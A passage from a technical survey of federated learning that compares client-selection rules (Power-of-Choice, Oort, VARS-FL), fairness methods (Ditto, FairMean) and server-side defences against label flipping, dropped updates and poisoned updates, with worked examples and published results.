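The sum in the numerator covers the clients the server selects when the global model is θ, and θ′ is the model used to measure their losses. Random selection always has a skew of 1. A skew of 2 means the selected clients' excess loss is twice the average. Cho and colleagues write ρ̄ for the smallest skew over all pairs of models, and ρ̃ for the largest skew when θ′ is the best overall model, θ*.

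After T local training steps, the expected excess loss satisfies

E[F(θ_T)] − F* ≤ (1/(T + γ)) × [4L(32τ²G² + σ²/m)/(3µ²ρ̄) + 8L²Γ/µ² + Lγ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/2] + (8LΓ/(3µ)) × (ρ̃/ρ̄ − 1).

L limits how quickly gradients can change, µ is the minimum curvature of each client's loss, and σ² is the gradient noise. Each client takes τ steps per round, γ equals 4L/µ, and G² is an upper limit on the expected squared size of a client's gradient. The learning rate at step t is 1/(µ(t + γ)).

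The term multiplied by 1/(T + γ) shrinks towards zero as training continues. A larger ρ̄ reduces part of this term, which is the theoretical reason for selecting clients with high losses. The last term does not depend on T, so longer training does not remove it. It is zero if clients are selected at random or if their best models do not conflict.

The theorem covers any selection rule that depends only on the current model, so it also applies to UpSampling with a fixed list of clients. For λ = 2 in the example, ρ̃ is 5/3 and ρ̄ is 2/3. The bound's permanent term is then 0.75, which is 12 times the actual permanent excess of 0.0625. The bound also doesn't guarantee faster convergence, because ρ̄ is below 1.

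Power-of-Choice has an even worse bound in this example if every client is a candidate. At x = 0 the server selects only target clients, which have no excess loss at x = 1, so ρ̄ is zero and the bound is infinite. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that ρ̄ is conservative. In real training, the model that determines the selection and the model being updated are only a few steps apart. The theorem also requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

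*Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a more recent bound with separate terms for selection bias, random variation in selection, and the drift caused by several steps of local training. Selection bias here means the difference between the expected gradient of the selected clients and the gradient of the overall loss. At x = 0.25 in the example, the overall gradient is zero, but the expected gradient with UpSampling is −0.5, so training keeps moving x upwards. A deterministic selection rule has no random variation, but it can still be biased.

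### Early results for Power-of-Choice

In 2020, Cho and colleagues compared selection methods on FashionMNIST with 100 clients and strongly non-IID data.

| Method | Clients per round | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10 | 172 | 71.2% |
| Random selection | 3 | 234 | 64.9% |
| Power-of-Choice, 6 candidates | 3 | 89 | 76.5% |
| Same, with losses estimated on a small batch | 3 | 80 | 76.6% |
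| Power-of-Choice with stored losses, 50 candidates | 3 | 98 | 76.6% |

Three clients chosen by loss did better than ten chosen at random. Asking candidates for their losses increased the average computing time per round from 0.36 to 0.48 seconds. The version with stored losses avoids most of this extra time by using the loss each client reported when it last took part. With strongly non-IID data, a pool of six candidates worked better than larger pools, which suggests that too strong a preference for high-loss clients can do harm.

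Stored losses can also be misleading. Cho, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning*, found that the version that uses them did worse than random selection on a synthetic dataset. Their alternative gives less weight to old losses and adds a bonus for clients the server has not selected recently. They also measured how even the clients' final losses were, on a scale where 1 means all are equal. With one client per round, random selection scored 0.43 and ordinary Power-of-Choice 0.75. This fits the worked example, in which Power-of-Choice moves the two groups' losses closer together.

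Cho, Wang and Joshi (2022), in *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning*, added a version that gradually reduces d to m. Selection starts biased and ends random, so the permanent error disappears. In simulations with quadratic losses, this version converged nearly as fast as the strongly biased one and reached the same minimum as random selection. As a defence against dropping, it would have the same weakness as dividing by selection probability. If the attack continued, x would drift back to 0.18 once selection became random.

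None of these experiments included an attacker. Power-of-Choice may have one advantage against a simple dropping attack, because a client that cannot report its loss cannot take up a place in the round. But an attacker could let the loss report through and then block the update. The blocked client's loss would stay high, so the server would keep selecting it. *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2026) still uses the method for ordinary training, as one of its selection criteria, with ten candidates for three places.

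### Oort's utility score

Power-of-Choice ignores how long each client takes. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, combine a client's loss and its speed in one score:

utility_i = |B_i| × √((1/|B_i|) Σ loss²) × (D/t_i)^α

B_i is the client's set of training examples, t_i is the time it needs for a round, and D is the preferred length of a round. The last factor applies only to clients that take longer than D, and a larger α penalises them more heavily.

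Squaring the losses favours clients with some very badly predicted examples. Suppose two clients each hold 100 examples with an average loss of 1. The first client's examples all have a loss of 1, so its utility is 100. Half of the second client's examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 2, so its utility is 141. If the second client takes twice the preferred time and α is 1, its utility falls to 71. A target population with older phones could therefore be selected less often, even if its data would improve the model. Oort reduces this risk by allowing longer rounds when the total utility of the selected clients starts to fall.

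Oort's server draws at random from the clients near or above the cut-off, with probabilities proportional to their utility, and gives a bonus to clients it has not selected for a long time. It reserves a fraction of the places for clients it has never tried, preferring fast devices among them. Oort also has safeguards against clients that report false losses.

In simulations with thousands to more than a million clients, Lai and colleagues found that Oort reached a given accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than existing selection methods, and that its final accuracy was 1.3% to 9.8% higher.

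### How VARS-FL scores clients

A high local loss may mean that a client has data the model still needs to learn, but it can also come from mislabelled or inherently ambiguous examples. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) instead measures how much each client's update improves the model on the server's own validation data.

1. For the first 15 rounds, it selects clients at random.
2. After each round, it computes the validation loss of the old global model and of each participant's own model. The fall in loss is δ_i, and the server sets it to zero if the loss rose.
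3. It divides each δ_i by the largest one in that round, and gives a small minimum score to clients with little or no improvement. The result is the quality score Q_i.
4. It averages each client's last five quality scores and multiplies the average by log(1 + p_i), where p_i is the number of rounds in which the client has taken part. This gives the client's reputation.
5. From round 16, it fills seven of the ten places with the clients that have the highest reputations and the other three at random from the rest.

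For example, if three clients change the validation loss by −0.10, −0.02 and +0.05, their quality scores are about 1, 0.2 and the minimum. The server combines the updates with standard FedAvg, which weights each update by how much data the client holds, so reputation affects only which clients are selected.

This score closely resembles the loss-difference score that Severi and colleagues introduced in 2022, which is also an average fall in loss.

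| | Loss-difference score with UpSampling | VARS-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | target class only | all classes |
| Update that raises the loss | negative score | small minimum score |
| Scaling within a round | none | divided by the round's best score |
| Rounds in the average | all in which the client took part | last five in which it took part |
| Effect of taking part often | none | raises reputation |
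| Selection | λ times the usual probability | seven highest reputations, three at random |

Scaling within a round corrects for improvements shrinking as training goes on. It also makes a client's score depend on who else took part. An improvement of 0.02 earns a score of 1 if it is the best in its round, but 0.2 if another client achieves 0.10. Using only five recent scores lets the server detect when a client has nothing new left to contribute.

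Other earlier methods used Shapley values to select clients. The method in *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) tries every client once and then always selects those with the highest accumulated values. The one in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) calculates each client's value separately for every class on a server validation set, and gives more weight to classes on which the model performs poorly.

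### Accuracy and speed

Lakas and Ferrag tested VARS-FL on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of network traffic from connected devices. The model learned to recognise normal traffic and 14 kinds of cyberattack, but nobody attacked the training itself. Each of the 100 clients held eight of the 15 classes on average, so most classes were much more widely spread among clients than the target classes in the 2022 dropping experiments. Ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds.

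The next table gives averages over three runs and the number of rounds each run needed to reach 80% accuracy. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and weights every class equally.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Test loss | Rounds to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.71% | 0.557 | 0.585 | 99, not reached, not reached |
| Oort | 68.66% | 0.518 | 0.812 | not reached in any run |
| Power-of-Choice | 79.25% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 99, 93, 67 |
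| VARS-FL | 81.85% | 0.642 | 0.494 | 63, 60, 58 |

VARS-FL had the best average on every measure and varied least in accuracy between runs. Both VARS-FL and Power-of-Choice reached 80% in all three runs, although Lakas and Ferrag describe VARS-FL as the only method that did so consistently. VARS-FL needed 36%, 35% and 13% fewer rounds than Power-of-Choice. It reached 75% after 16 to 20 rounds, compared with 27 to 32 for FedAvg, although it selected clients in the same way as FedAvg for the first 15 rounds.

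Oort's accuracy fluctuated sharply throughout training and ended below that of random selection, the opposite of what Lai and colleagues had found. Lakas and Ferrag attribute this to the use of local loss. Some classes in this dataset may be hard to tell apart, in which case clients with those classes would keep being selected for their high losses without improving the model. Power-of-Choice also uses local loss but did better than FedAvg, perhaps because its random draw of candidates limited how often the same clients took part.

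### Recall by class

Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model classifies correctly. For a target class, this is the same as target accuracy. These figures come from a single run.

| Class | FedAvg | Oort | Power-of-Choice | VARS-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scanning | 41% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| DDoS over HTTP | 40% | 76% | 58% | 67% |
| Ransomware | 39% | 66% | 26% | 64% |
| Uploading | 15% | 84% | 46% | 37% |
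| Fingerprinting | 10% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Password | 7% | 4% | 1% | 13% |
| DDoS over TCP | 95% | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| SQL injection | 91% | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Backdoor | 90% | 0% | 92% | 79% |
| Average of all 15 classes | 56% | 51% | 61% | 65% |

VARS-FL improved recall on six of the eight classes where FedAvg's recall was below 50%. The other two, which are not in the table, stayed at about 31% and 6%. Some of the gains were measured on few examples. The test set contains only about 150 examples of fingerprinting, so the rise from 10% to 23% means about 19 more correct answers.

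Recall on the Backdoor class, which is a type of traffic here and not a poisoning attack, fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Lakas and Ferrag attribute this to the model already recognising the class well, so clients with Backdoor data could lower the validation loss only slightly and lost reputation. These clients should regain reputation if the model forgets enough of the class, but only after the server selects them again. Oort's result was more extreme, with the best recall on uploading but no Backdoor traffic recognised.

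### The validation set determines which clients score well

VARS-FL can work against a dropping attack only if the validation data include the group under attack. In the worked example, suppose the validation set has the same mix as the population, so its loss is lowest at x = 0.25. If an attacker blocks five target clients and x drifts towards 0.18, updates from the remaining target clients lower the validation loss because they push x back up. These clients gain reputation, so the server selects them more often. Once x is above 0.25, the other clients score better.

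VARS-FL should therefore bring x back to about 0.25, its value without an attack, as long as each client's local training is short enough not to overshoot that point badly. UpSampling would bring x to 0.4. If the validation set contained equal amounts of data from both groups, the balance point for VARS-FL would be 0.5. These predictions come from a very simple model, and Lakas and Ferrag did not test blocked clients.

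They did test a different validation set. The original had 110,407 examples in their natural proportions, and the alternative had 150 examples of each class, or 2,250 in total. Accuracy fell only from 81.85% to 81.61%, and macro F1 from 0.642 to 0.637. Precision fell from 80% to 74%, but it varied by several points between runs. The smaller set reduces the server's computation, because the server runs every participant's model on the whole validation set in each round.

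Lakas and Ferrag argue that the validation set's class mix matters little because the score is the difference between two losses on the same data, so imbalance largely cancels out. It does not cancel for a client that helps only one class, because its score is proportional to that class's share of the validation set. The original and balanced validation sets each contain about 150 fingerprinting examples, which make up 0.14% of the original set and 6.7% of the balanced one, so the same improvement in that class would lower the loss about 49 times as much on the balanced set. The two sets may have given similar overall results because most clients held several classes, and those that helped a rare class often helped common ones too. If only a few clients hold the target class, a balanced set would be safer.

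### Random places and new clients

The three random places let the server find useful clients it has missed and limit how far the selection can move away from the whole population. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random in each of 15 rounds, about 21% never take part. These clients have a reputation of zero when the ranking begins, so they can enter only through the random places.

While the same seven clients lead the ranking, each of the other 93 has a 3/93 chance of selection per round, or about one round in 31. UpSampling would give them the same chance with k_S = 7 and λ = 10. In the 2022 DBPedia experiments, which used λ = 2, the clients outside the top group were each selected in about one round in nine. VARS-FL is therefore much more selective in any given round, although its leading clients can change from round to round.

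A newly discovered client also has trouble staying selected. Its reputation after one round with a perfect quality score of 1 is log 2, or 0.69. A client that has taken part 36 times has a higher reputation as long as its recent average score is above 0.19, because that average is multiplied by log 37, or 3.6. Lakas and Ferrag intended the logarithm to stop participation alone from deciding selection, but established clients still have a large advantage. If an attacker blocked the leading target clients, the server could be slow to promote others that hold the same data.

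Lakas and Ferrag leave a convergence proof for VARS-FL to future work. The Power-of-Choice bound requires strongly convex losses and a selection rule that depends only on the current model, so it does not apply to VARS-FL, which trains a neural network and selects clients by their past scores.

VARS-FL also assumes that all clients are honest. A client whose update greatly damages the model receives the same minimum score as one with nothing new to offer, and the server still includes the harmful update in the average. Under the 2022 score, a single very harmful update could pull down a client's average score for the rest of training. Under VARS-FL, that update produces only one low score out of five, which is dropped after the client's next five appearances.

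## Ditto and FairMean: favouring badly served clients without favouring attackers

Power-of-Choice and Oort favour clients with high losses because this can speed up training. Fairness methods favour the same clients so that the model works about equally well for everyone. Both approaches can give an attacker extra influence, because a client with false labels also has a high loss. Ditto deals with this by giving each client a personal model, and FairMean by limiting how much extra weight a client can get for a high loss.

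### What fairness means here

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) calls one model fairer than another if its test loss has a smaller standard deviation across clients, excluding any malicious ones. A model that is 40% accurate for every client is perfectly fair by this standard, so researchers also report average accuracy and often the accuracy of the worst-served client.

A model can perform equally well for every client and still treat demographic groups unequally. Suppose two hospitals each treat equal numbers of men and women, and the model is 90% accurate for men and 70% for women at both. Its overall accuracy is 80% at each hospital, despite the difference between men and women. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who exploit this by making the model less fair to certain groups while keeping accuracy close to normal. Defences that look for unusual updates can miss these attackers.

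Fairness can also apply to how clients are selected. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, calls this participation fairness. The simplest version gives every client the same chance of selection, and another sets a minimum number of times each client must take part.

UpSampling deliberately gives up equal chances of selection. If the target clients were badly served, this makes performance more even, but it can overcorrect. In the earlier example with a single-number model, λ = 2 gave all clients the same loss, and λ = 3 swapped the two groups' original losses.

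UpSampling can help a demographic group only if its members' data are held mostly by certain clients. If every hospital treats men and women in equal numbers, choosing different hospitals does not change the proportion of each. A neglected group that is missing from the server's sample may even end up worse off, as in the earlier example of a minority dialect.

### Why a high loss is ambiguous

Suppose three clients take part in a round. An ordinary client has a loss of 0.5, an honest but badly served client has 1.5, and a client with false labels has 3. If the server weights updates in proportion to loss, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The poisoned client outweighs the two honest ones together, and the badly served client, which the rule is meant to help, gets less than the third it would have had under equal weights.

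Two common fairness methods work in a similar way. In q-FFL, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, so q = 0 gives equal weights and q = 1 gives the weights above. TERM minimises

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss)),

where t sets the strength of the preference for high losses. Its weights are proportional to e^(t × loss). For t = 1 they are 6%, 17% and 77% in the example, and for t = 2 the poisoned client gets 95%.

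The size of an update is not enough to tell which clients are honest. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 3 and an original update of size 1 sends a message of size 3, and so does a client with a loss of 1 and an original update of size 3. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server which receives only the multiplied update cannot tell from its size alone how much is due to the loss and how much to the original update.

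### Ditto's personal models

Li and colleagues first posted Ditto in 2020 and tested how fair methods perform when some clients train on random labels. The next table shows honest clients' average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, with the standard deviation across those clients in brackets. TERM used t = 1.

| Clients with false labels | Ordinary global model | TERM | Each client trains alone | Ditto |
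|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% (8) | 90.9% (7) | 87.6% (10) | 94.3% (6) |
| 20% | 89.7% (8) | 75.1% (12) | 87.4% (10) | 94.4% (7) |
| 50% | 85.5% (10) | 63.7% (13) | 87.6% (11) | 93.7% (7) |
| 80% | 75.3% (13) | 54.7% (11) | 87.9% (10) | 90.7% (10) |

With 20% of clients corrupted, TERM lost almost 16 points of accuracy, while the ordinary model lost less than two. TERM's accuracy also became less even across clients than the ordinary model's. Larger values of t reduced accuracy further.

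In Ditto, the clients train a global model w as usual, and each client i also trains a personal model v_i that it never sends to the server. The personal model minimises

F_i(v_i) + (r/2) × ‖v_i − w‖²,

where F_i is the loss on the client's own data and r sets how strongly the global model pulls on the personal one. With r = 0, the client trains alone. With a very large r, it uses the global model.

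For example, suppose the model is a single number, a client's own data favour the value 1, and attackers have moved the global model to −2. If F_i is half the squared distance from 1, the personal model is (1 − 2r)/(1 + r). This is −0.5 for r = 1 and 0.73 for r = 0.1. A small r gives more protection but makes the client rely more on its own examples, which may be very few.

Li and colleagues derived the best r for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number:

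r* = (σ²/S) × n / (nτ² + a(τ_a² − τ²)/(n − 1)).

Each of the n clients has S examples with noise variance σ², and a of the clients are malicious. The true values have variance τ² among honest clients and a larger variance τ_a² among malicious ones. With n = 100, S = 10, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and no attackers, r* is 1. If 50 clients are malicious and their values are ten times as widely spread, r* falls to 0.67. In this problem the same r gives both the lowest average error and the most even results.

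Much of Ditto's protection comes from clients' own data. When half the clients sent enlarged malicious updates, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 27.5% for the global model, 87.3% for Ditto and 87.6% for models that clients trained alone. The experiments also assumed that clients chose r knowing whether an attack was strong. Protecting the global model can also help. On a handwriting dataset with 10% of clients sending enlarged updates, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%.

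Li and colleagues did not test dropping attacks. If an attacker blocks a target client's uploads, the client could still train a personal model on its own examples. But 45 of the 60 clients in the 2022 DBPedia experiments had no examples of the target class, so they could not learn to recognise it by training personal models.

Later results were less favourable to Ditto. *FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round. Ditto's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 34.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 74.2% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10, while plain FedAvg reached 95.8% and 81.7% on the corrupted data. Ditto may have failed to converge here, since its loss was still unstable after 10,000 rounds in a related test with random noise on CIFAR-10.

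FedTilt adds TERM-style weights to Ditto's personal models and allows t to be negative, which favours low losses. With t = −1, the three clients in the example would get weights of 69%, 25% and 6%. The poisoned client would have little influence, but the badly served client would also lose weight. FedTilt can use different values of t for clients, classes and single examples, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no setting gives both the best fairness and the best robustness.

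### How FairMean caps the weight

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, returned to a single global model in September 2026. Their method still favours high losses, but the extra weight has a limit. In each round:

1. The server sends the model to all clients.
2. Each client computes its loss z and its gradient.
3. The client multiplies the gradient by a(z) and sends the result.
4. The server takes the plain average and updates the model.

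The weight is

a(z) = 1 + κ × z/(z + τ).

It starts at 1 for a loss of zero and approaches 1 + κ as the loss grows. At z = τ it is halfway between the two. The next table shows each client's share of the total weight in the example, with τ = 1.

| Weighting | Ordinary client | Badly served client | Poisoned client | Poisoned client if its loss were 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
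| Proportional to loss | 10% | 30% | 60% | 94% |
| FairMean, κ = 1 | 28% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| FairMean, κ = 4 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 46% |

The cap removes most of the attacker's advantage, but the poisoned client still gets the largest share because its loss is the highest. The badly served client gains only one or two points over equal weighting.

These weights come from changing the loss that training minimises. FairMean replaces each client's loss z with

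φ(z) = z + κ[z − τ log(1 + z/τ)],

whose slope is a(z). The curve gets steeper as z grows, so uneven losses cost more than even ones. With κ = τ = 1, two clients with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 have an average φ of 1.339, compared with 1.307 if both have a loss of 1. Training would therefore accept an average loss of up to about 1.02 to make the two equal, which is a mild preference. Zheng and colleagues prove that, without poisoning, the best model under φ is at least as even as the best model under the ordinary average loss. They measure unevenness by a quantity closely related to the variance of the losses. The proof concerns the best possible model, which neural-network training may not find.

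### FairMean's guarantee under poisoning

Let δ be the fraction of clients with false labels. A limits how far a poisoned client's gradient can be from the honest average, and G limits the size of an honest client's gradient. The error that poisoning adds to the server's averaged gradient is at most

ε = δ × [(1 + κ)A + 2κG].

Let Φ be the average of φ over the honest clients. If the step size α is small enough, then after T rounds

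average of ‖∇Φ‖² ≤ 2Φ(w_0)/(αT) + ε²,

where w_0 is the starting model. The first term shrinks towards zero with more training. The second does not, but it is proportional to δ², so halving the number of poisoned clients cuts it to a quarter. The bound for silenced clients was proportional to the silenced fraction itself because it limited differences between clients only on average. Here A applies to every poisoned client.

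Favouring high losses weakens this guarantee. If A = G = 1 and a fifth of the clients are poisoned, ε² rises from 0.04 with plain averaging (κ = 0) to 0.64 with κ = 1. The theorem bounds a gradient, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy for the worst-served client.

The guarantee depends on malicious clients following the protocol, which means they may change labels but must compute their own weights honestly. An attacker who controls a client's software could multiply its update by 10, as in the 2022 poisoning experiments, and FairMean's cap would not prevent this. The theory also assumes that every client takes part in every round and sends a gradient computed at the current model, so it does not cover ordinary FedAvg with client selection.

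### FairMean on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Zheng and colleagues used ten clients, two of them poisoned, with strongly non-IID data on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less skewed data on Fashion-MNIST. In the pairwise attack, poisoned clients relabelled class 0 as 9, class 1 as 8 and so on. The next table gives the results for honest clients, with the variance of their accuracies in squared percentage points (lower is fairer). AdaFed is designed to find an update that lowers every client's loss, and H-nobs combines q-FFL with a rule that discards the largest updates. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each model parameter.

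| Method | CIFAR-10: average | Variance | Worst client | Fashion-MNIST: average | Variance | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.0% | 203 | 33.0% | 75.7% | 153 | 55.8% |
| q-FFL | 62.7% | 131 | 38.4% | 82.6% | 48 | 66.3% |
| AdaFed | 61.7% | 106 | 50.5% | 73.1% | 139 | 55.0% |
| H-nobs | 56.4% | 161 | 41.2% | 84.0% | 68 | 67.5% |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 34.3% | 380 | 8.7% | 63.1% | 466 | 19.4% |
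| FairMean | 61.4% | 99 | 51.0% | 82.6% | 32 | 71.3% |

FairMean also had the lowest variance and the highest worst-client accuracy when poisoned clients chose wrong labels at random. Its worst client reached 52.0% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 37.6% and 58.2% for FedAvg.

The improvement over FedAvg is large, but the lead over the next best method is small in most cases. For the worst client, that lead ranged from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and the published tables do not show how much results varied between runs. Without an attack, q-FFL served the worst client slightly better than FairMean on both datasets (57.2% against 55.9%, and 81.3% against 80.4%).

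Uncapped q-FFL did better than FedAvg in all four tests with poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with Ditto's results for TERM. One likely reason is that TERM's exponential weights rise much faster with the loss than q-FFL's do. A moderate preference for clients with high losses may therefore do little harm when only a fifth of the clients are poisoned. With 30% poisoned on Fashion-MNIST, the worst client still had 56.2% accuracy with q-FFL and 60.9% with FairMean.

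Like other ways of weighting updates, FairMean cannot make up for blocked ones. With κ = 1, it also never gives one client more than twice the weight of another.

### Own loss or progress on server data

A client's own loss measures how badly the current model fits its data. The loss-difference score measures how much the client's update helps on the server's data. The two scores go wrong for different clients:

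| Client | Score from its own loss | Score from server data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, badly served, group present in server data | high, correctly | high, correctly |
| Honest, badly served, group missing from server data | high, correctly | often low, wrongly |
| Honest, with labels that are ambiguous or wrong by accident | high, often wrongly | usually low |
| Deliberately false labels | high, wrongly | low, if the server data cover the affected classes |

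A client's loss on its own data can reveal a neglected group the operator never thought of, but it cannot show whether the client's labels are true. The operator can use data held on the server to detect false labels, but only in the groups and classes that data covers.

Even a server sample that covers every class can put unusual clients at a disadvantage. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, trained a reference update on 500 held-out CIFAR-10 images. They scored each client by how much closer it brought the combined update to this reference, and used the scores as weights. Of 100 clients, 50 had typical data, 30 had very uneven mixes of classes, and 20 were malicious, with systematically wrong labels. All the malicious clients ended with a weight of zero, but so did many of the honest clients with uneven data.

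A client with data from only two classes naturally sends an update that differs from one trained on all ten. UpSampling avoids this problem for the target clients because it tests their updates on the target class alone.

### Defences that exclude honest clients with rare data

Many defences against poisoning treat unusual updates as suspicious. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, measured how one such defence changed the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst classes. They used ten clients, one of which planted a backdoor. For each model parameter, the server counted how many clients' updates moved it in the same direction. If too few did, the server moved it the opposite way.

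On CIFAR-10, when clients' data differed greatly, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 30%. But the accuracy gap between the best and worst class grew from 57 to 90 points, so the model recognised the worst class less than 10% of the time. Overall accuracy fell from 72% to 57%. On Fashion-MNIST, the defence had almost no effect on the gap when clients' data were fairly similar, but widened it from 34 to 52 points when they differed most.

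The trimmed mean in the FairMean experiments caused similar harm. With random false labels on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy of any honest client was 0.5% under the trimmed mean and 37.6% under plain FedAvg. When only a few clients have data for each class, the extreme values may be the only ones that carry information about it.

Discarding large updates is especially risky when a fairness method has just enlarged them. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how often H-nobs rejected updates from honest clients whose losses were in the top fifth. Across four datasets and seven attacks, it rejected 22% to 36% of these updates, and up to 92% under the worst attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

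FUSE, their alternative, uses 20 labelled examples per class to calculate a typical update for each class. It rejects updates that are too large or that do not look like a mixture of these typical updates. It rejected 86% to almost 100% of malicious updates and at most 10% of those from high-loss honest clients, except against one attack on news articles, where it rejected no malicious updates and 68% of the high-loss honest ones. An attack designed to resemble an ordinary mixture of classes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

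FUSE's operator must set in advance how many updates to reject. In one test on MNIST, this number stayed at four while the actual number of attackers fell from four to zero. Accuracy held up, but in the worst case the share of honest clients' fairness weight that the server kept fell from 84% to 61%. Guarding against an attack that doesn't happen can therefore reduce the influence of badly served clients.

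Taik and colleagues point out that wrongly excluded clients may also lose payments, reputation and future chances to take part. When the client is a hospital or a bank, its patients or customers are harmed by the worse model. Fewer than 10% of the papers in their review tested fairness on data from the field in question. The experiments above likewise divide standard datasets among simulated clients, so they show that the harm can occur, but not how often it would in a real hospital network.

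## Honest Score Client Selection and other tests of updates on server data

A server with trusted, labelled data can test each update before using it. UpSampling uses such tests to decide which clients to select in later rounds. Other defences use them within the same round to decide which updates to keep or how much weight to give each one. These defences can therefore stop a poisoned update the first time it arrives, but they cannot replace an update that an attacker has blocked.

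### How the honest score works

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, designed a defence against label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel their examples of one class as another. The server needs a clean evaluation set that covers every class equally. In each round:

1. All clients train and send their updates as usual.
2. The server measures each client's model on the evaluation set, one class at a time.
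3. It measures the global model in the same way and subtracts each accuracy from 1. The result is the class's risk.
4. It multiplies the client's accuracy on each class by that class's risk and adds up the products. The sum is the client's honest score.
5. It averages the updates with the highest scores, keeping a share fixed in advance.

Despite the name, the server chooses among finished updates and does not change which clients train.

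For example, if the global model recognises 90% of class A, 80% of class B and 30% of class C, the risks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Client | Class A | Class B | Class C | Average accuracy | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, few examples of C | 90% | 85% | 25% | 66.7% | 0.435 |
| Honest, many examples of C | 75% | 65% | 60% | 66.7% | 0.625 |
| Malicious, relabels C | 98% | 97% | 5% | 66.7% | 0.327 |

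The first client's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.435. All three clients have the same average accuracy, but the malicious one has the lowest honest score. If the server keeps two updates, it discards the poisoned one.

The server does not need to know which class is under attack, because any class the model recognises poorly gets a high risk. But a class the model still recognises well has almost no influence on the score. If the global model's accuracy on C were 95%, the three scores would be 0.273, 0.235 and 0.295, and the malicious client would rank first. In this example, the server discards the malicious update only once accuracy on C has fallen below about 84%.

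Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Ditto) argue that an attacker always scores lower than an honest client once the attack has taken effect. The gap is roughly the attacked class's risk times the difference in accuracy on that class. This assumes that honest and malicious clients do equally well on all other classes and that honest clients do better on the attacked one. But an honest client with no examples of the attacked class, like most clients in the 2022 DBPedia experiments, may forget that class during local training and score as low as the attacker.

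### Accuracy on the attacked class

Most studies of these defences report only overall accuracy, but Li and colleagues also reported accuracy on the attacked class. They trained a small neural network for 100 rounds with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The attackers relabelled 5s as 8s in MNIST and sandals as bags in Fashion-MNIST. The evaluation set had 3,000 images, equal to 5% of the training data. In the non-IID settings, 80% or 90% of each client's data came from its main classes.

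The table gives accuracy on the attacked class. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and FLTrust weights updates by their direction, as explained below.

| Dataset and share of data from favoured classes | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% | 0% | 38% | 34% | 0% | 65% |
| MNIST, 90% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% | 0% | 34% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
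| Fashion-MNIST, 90% | 0% | 23% | 10% | 11% | 77% |

For comparison, FedAvg without an attack and with IID data recognised about 57% to 60% of 5s and 66% of sandals. The honest score did better even under attack, probably because it favours updates that help the weakest classes. It also stayed accurate when the share of malicious clients changed. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% skew, accuracy on sandals was 71%, 78% and 75% when 15%, 25% and 35% of clients were malicious.

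The attack may not explain all of the accuracy the other defences lost. Li and colleagues did not run FedAvg on the skewed data without an attack, so it is unclear how much the skew alone reduced accuracy. On MNIST, FLTrust also recognised none of the 8s, although the attackers had not relabelled any. The tables also give two different figures, 20% and 0.8%, for the trimmed mean's accuracy on sandals in the same setting.

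The honest score did not fix the model's poor accuracy on every weak class. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% skew, the model recognised only 23% of shirts, compared with 40% for FedAvg on IID data. Shirts should have had the highest risk of any class, so a high risk does not guarantee that the model will learn a class.

### Knowing how many updates to discard

Li and colleagues assume that the server knows the share of malicious clients and leave the case of an unknown share to future work. If five of 20 clients are malicious and the server discards only two updates, it accepts at least three poisoned ones in every round. If it discards ten, it loses at least five honest ones, which may include the only updates from a small group.

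Random client selection causes errors even when the server knows the exact share of malicious clients. Suppose 15 of 60 clients are malicious, and the server selects ten per round and discards the three updates with the lowest scores. About 21% of rounds will include four or more malicious clients, so the server will accept at least one poisoned update in those rounds even if it ranks the updates perfectly. The 2023 experiments avoided this problem because all 20 clients took part in every round.

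### FLTrust and the direction of an update

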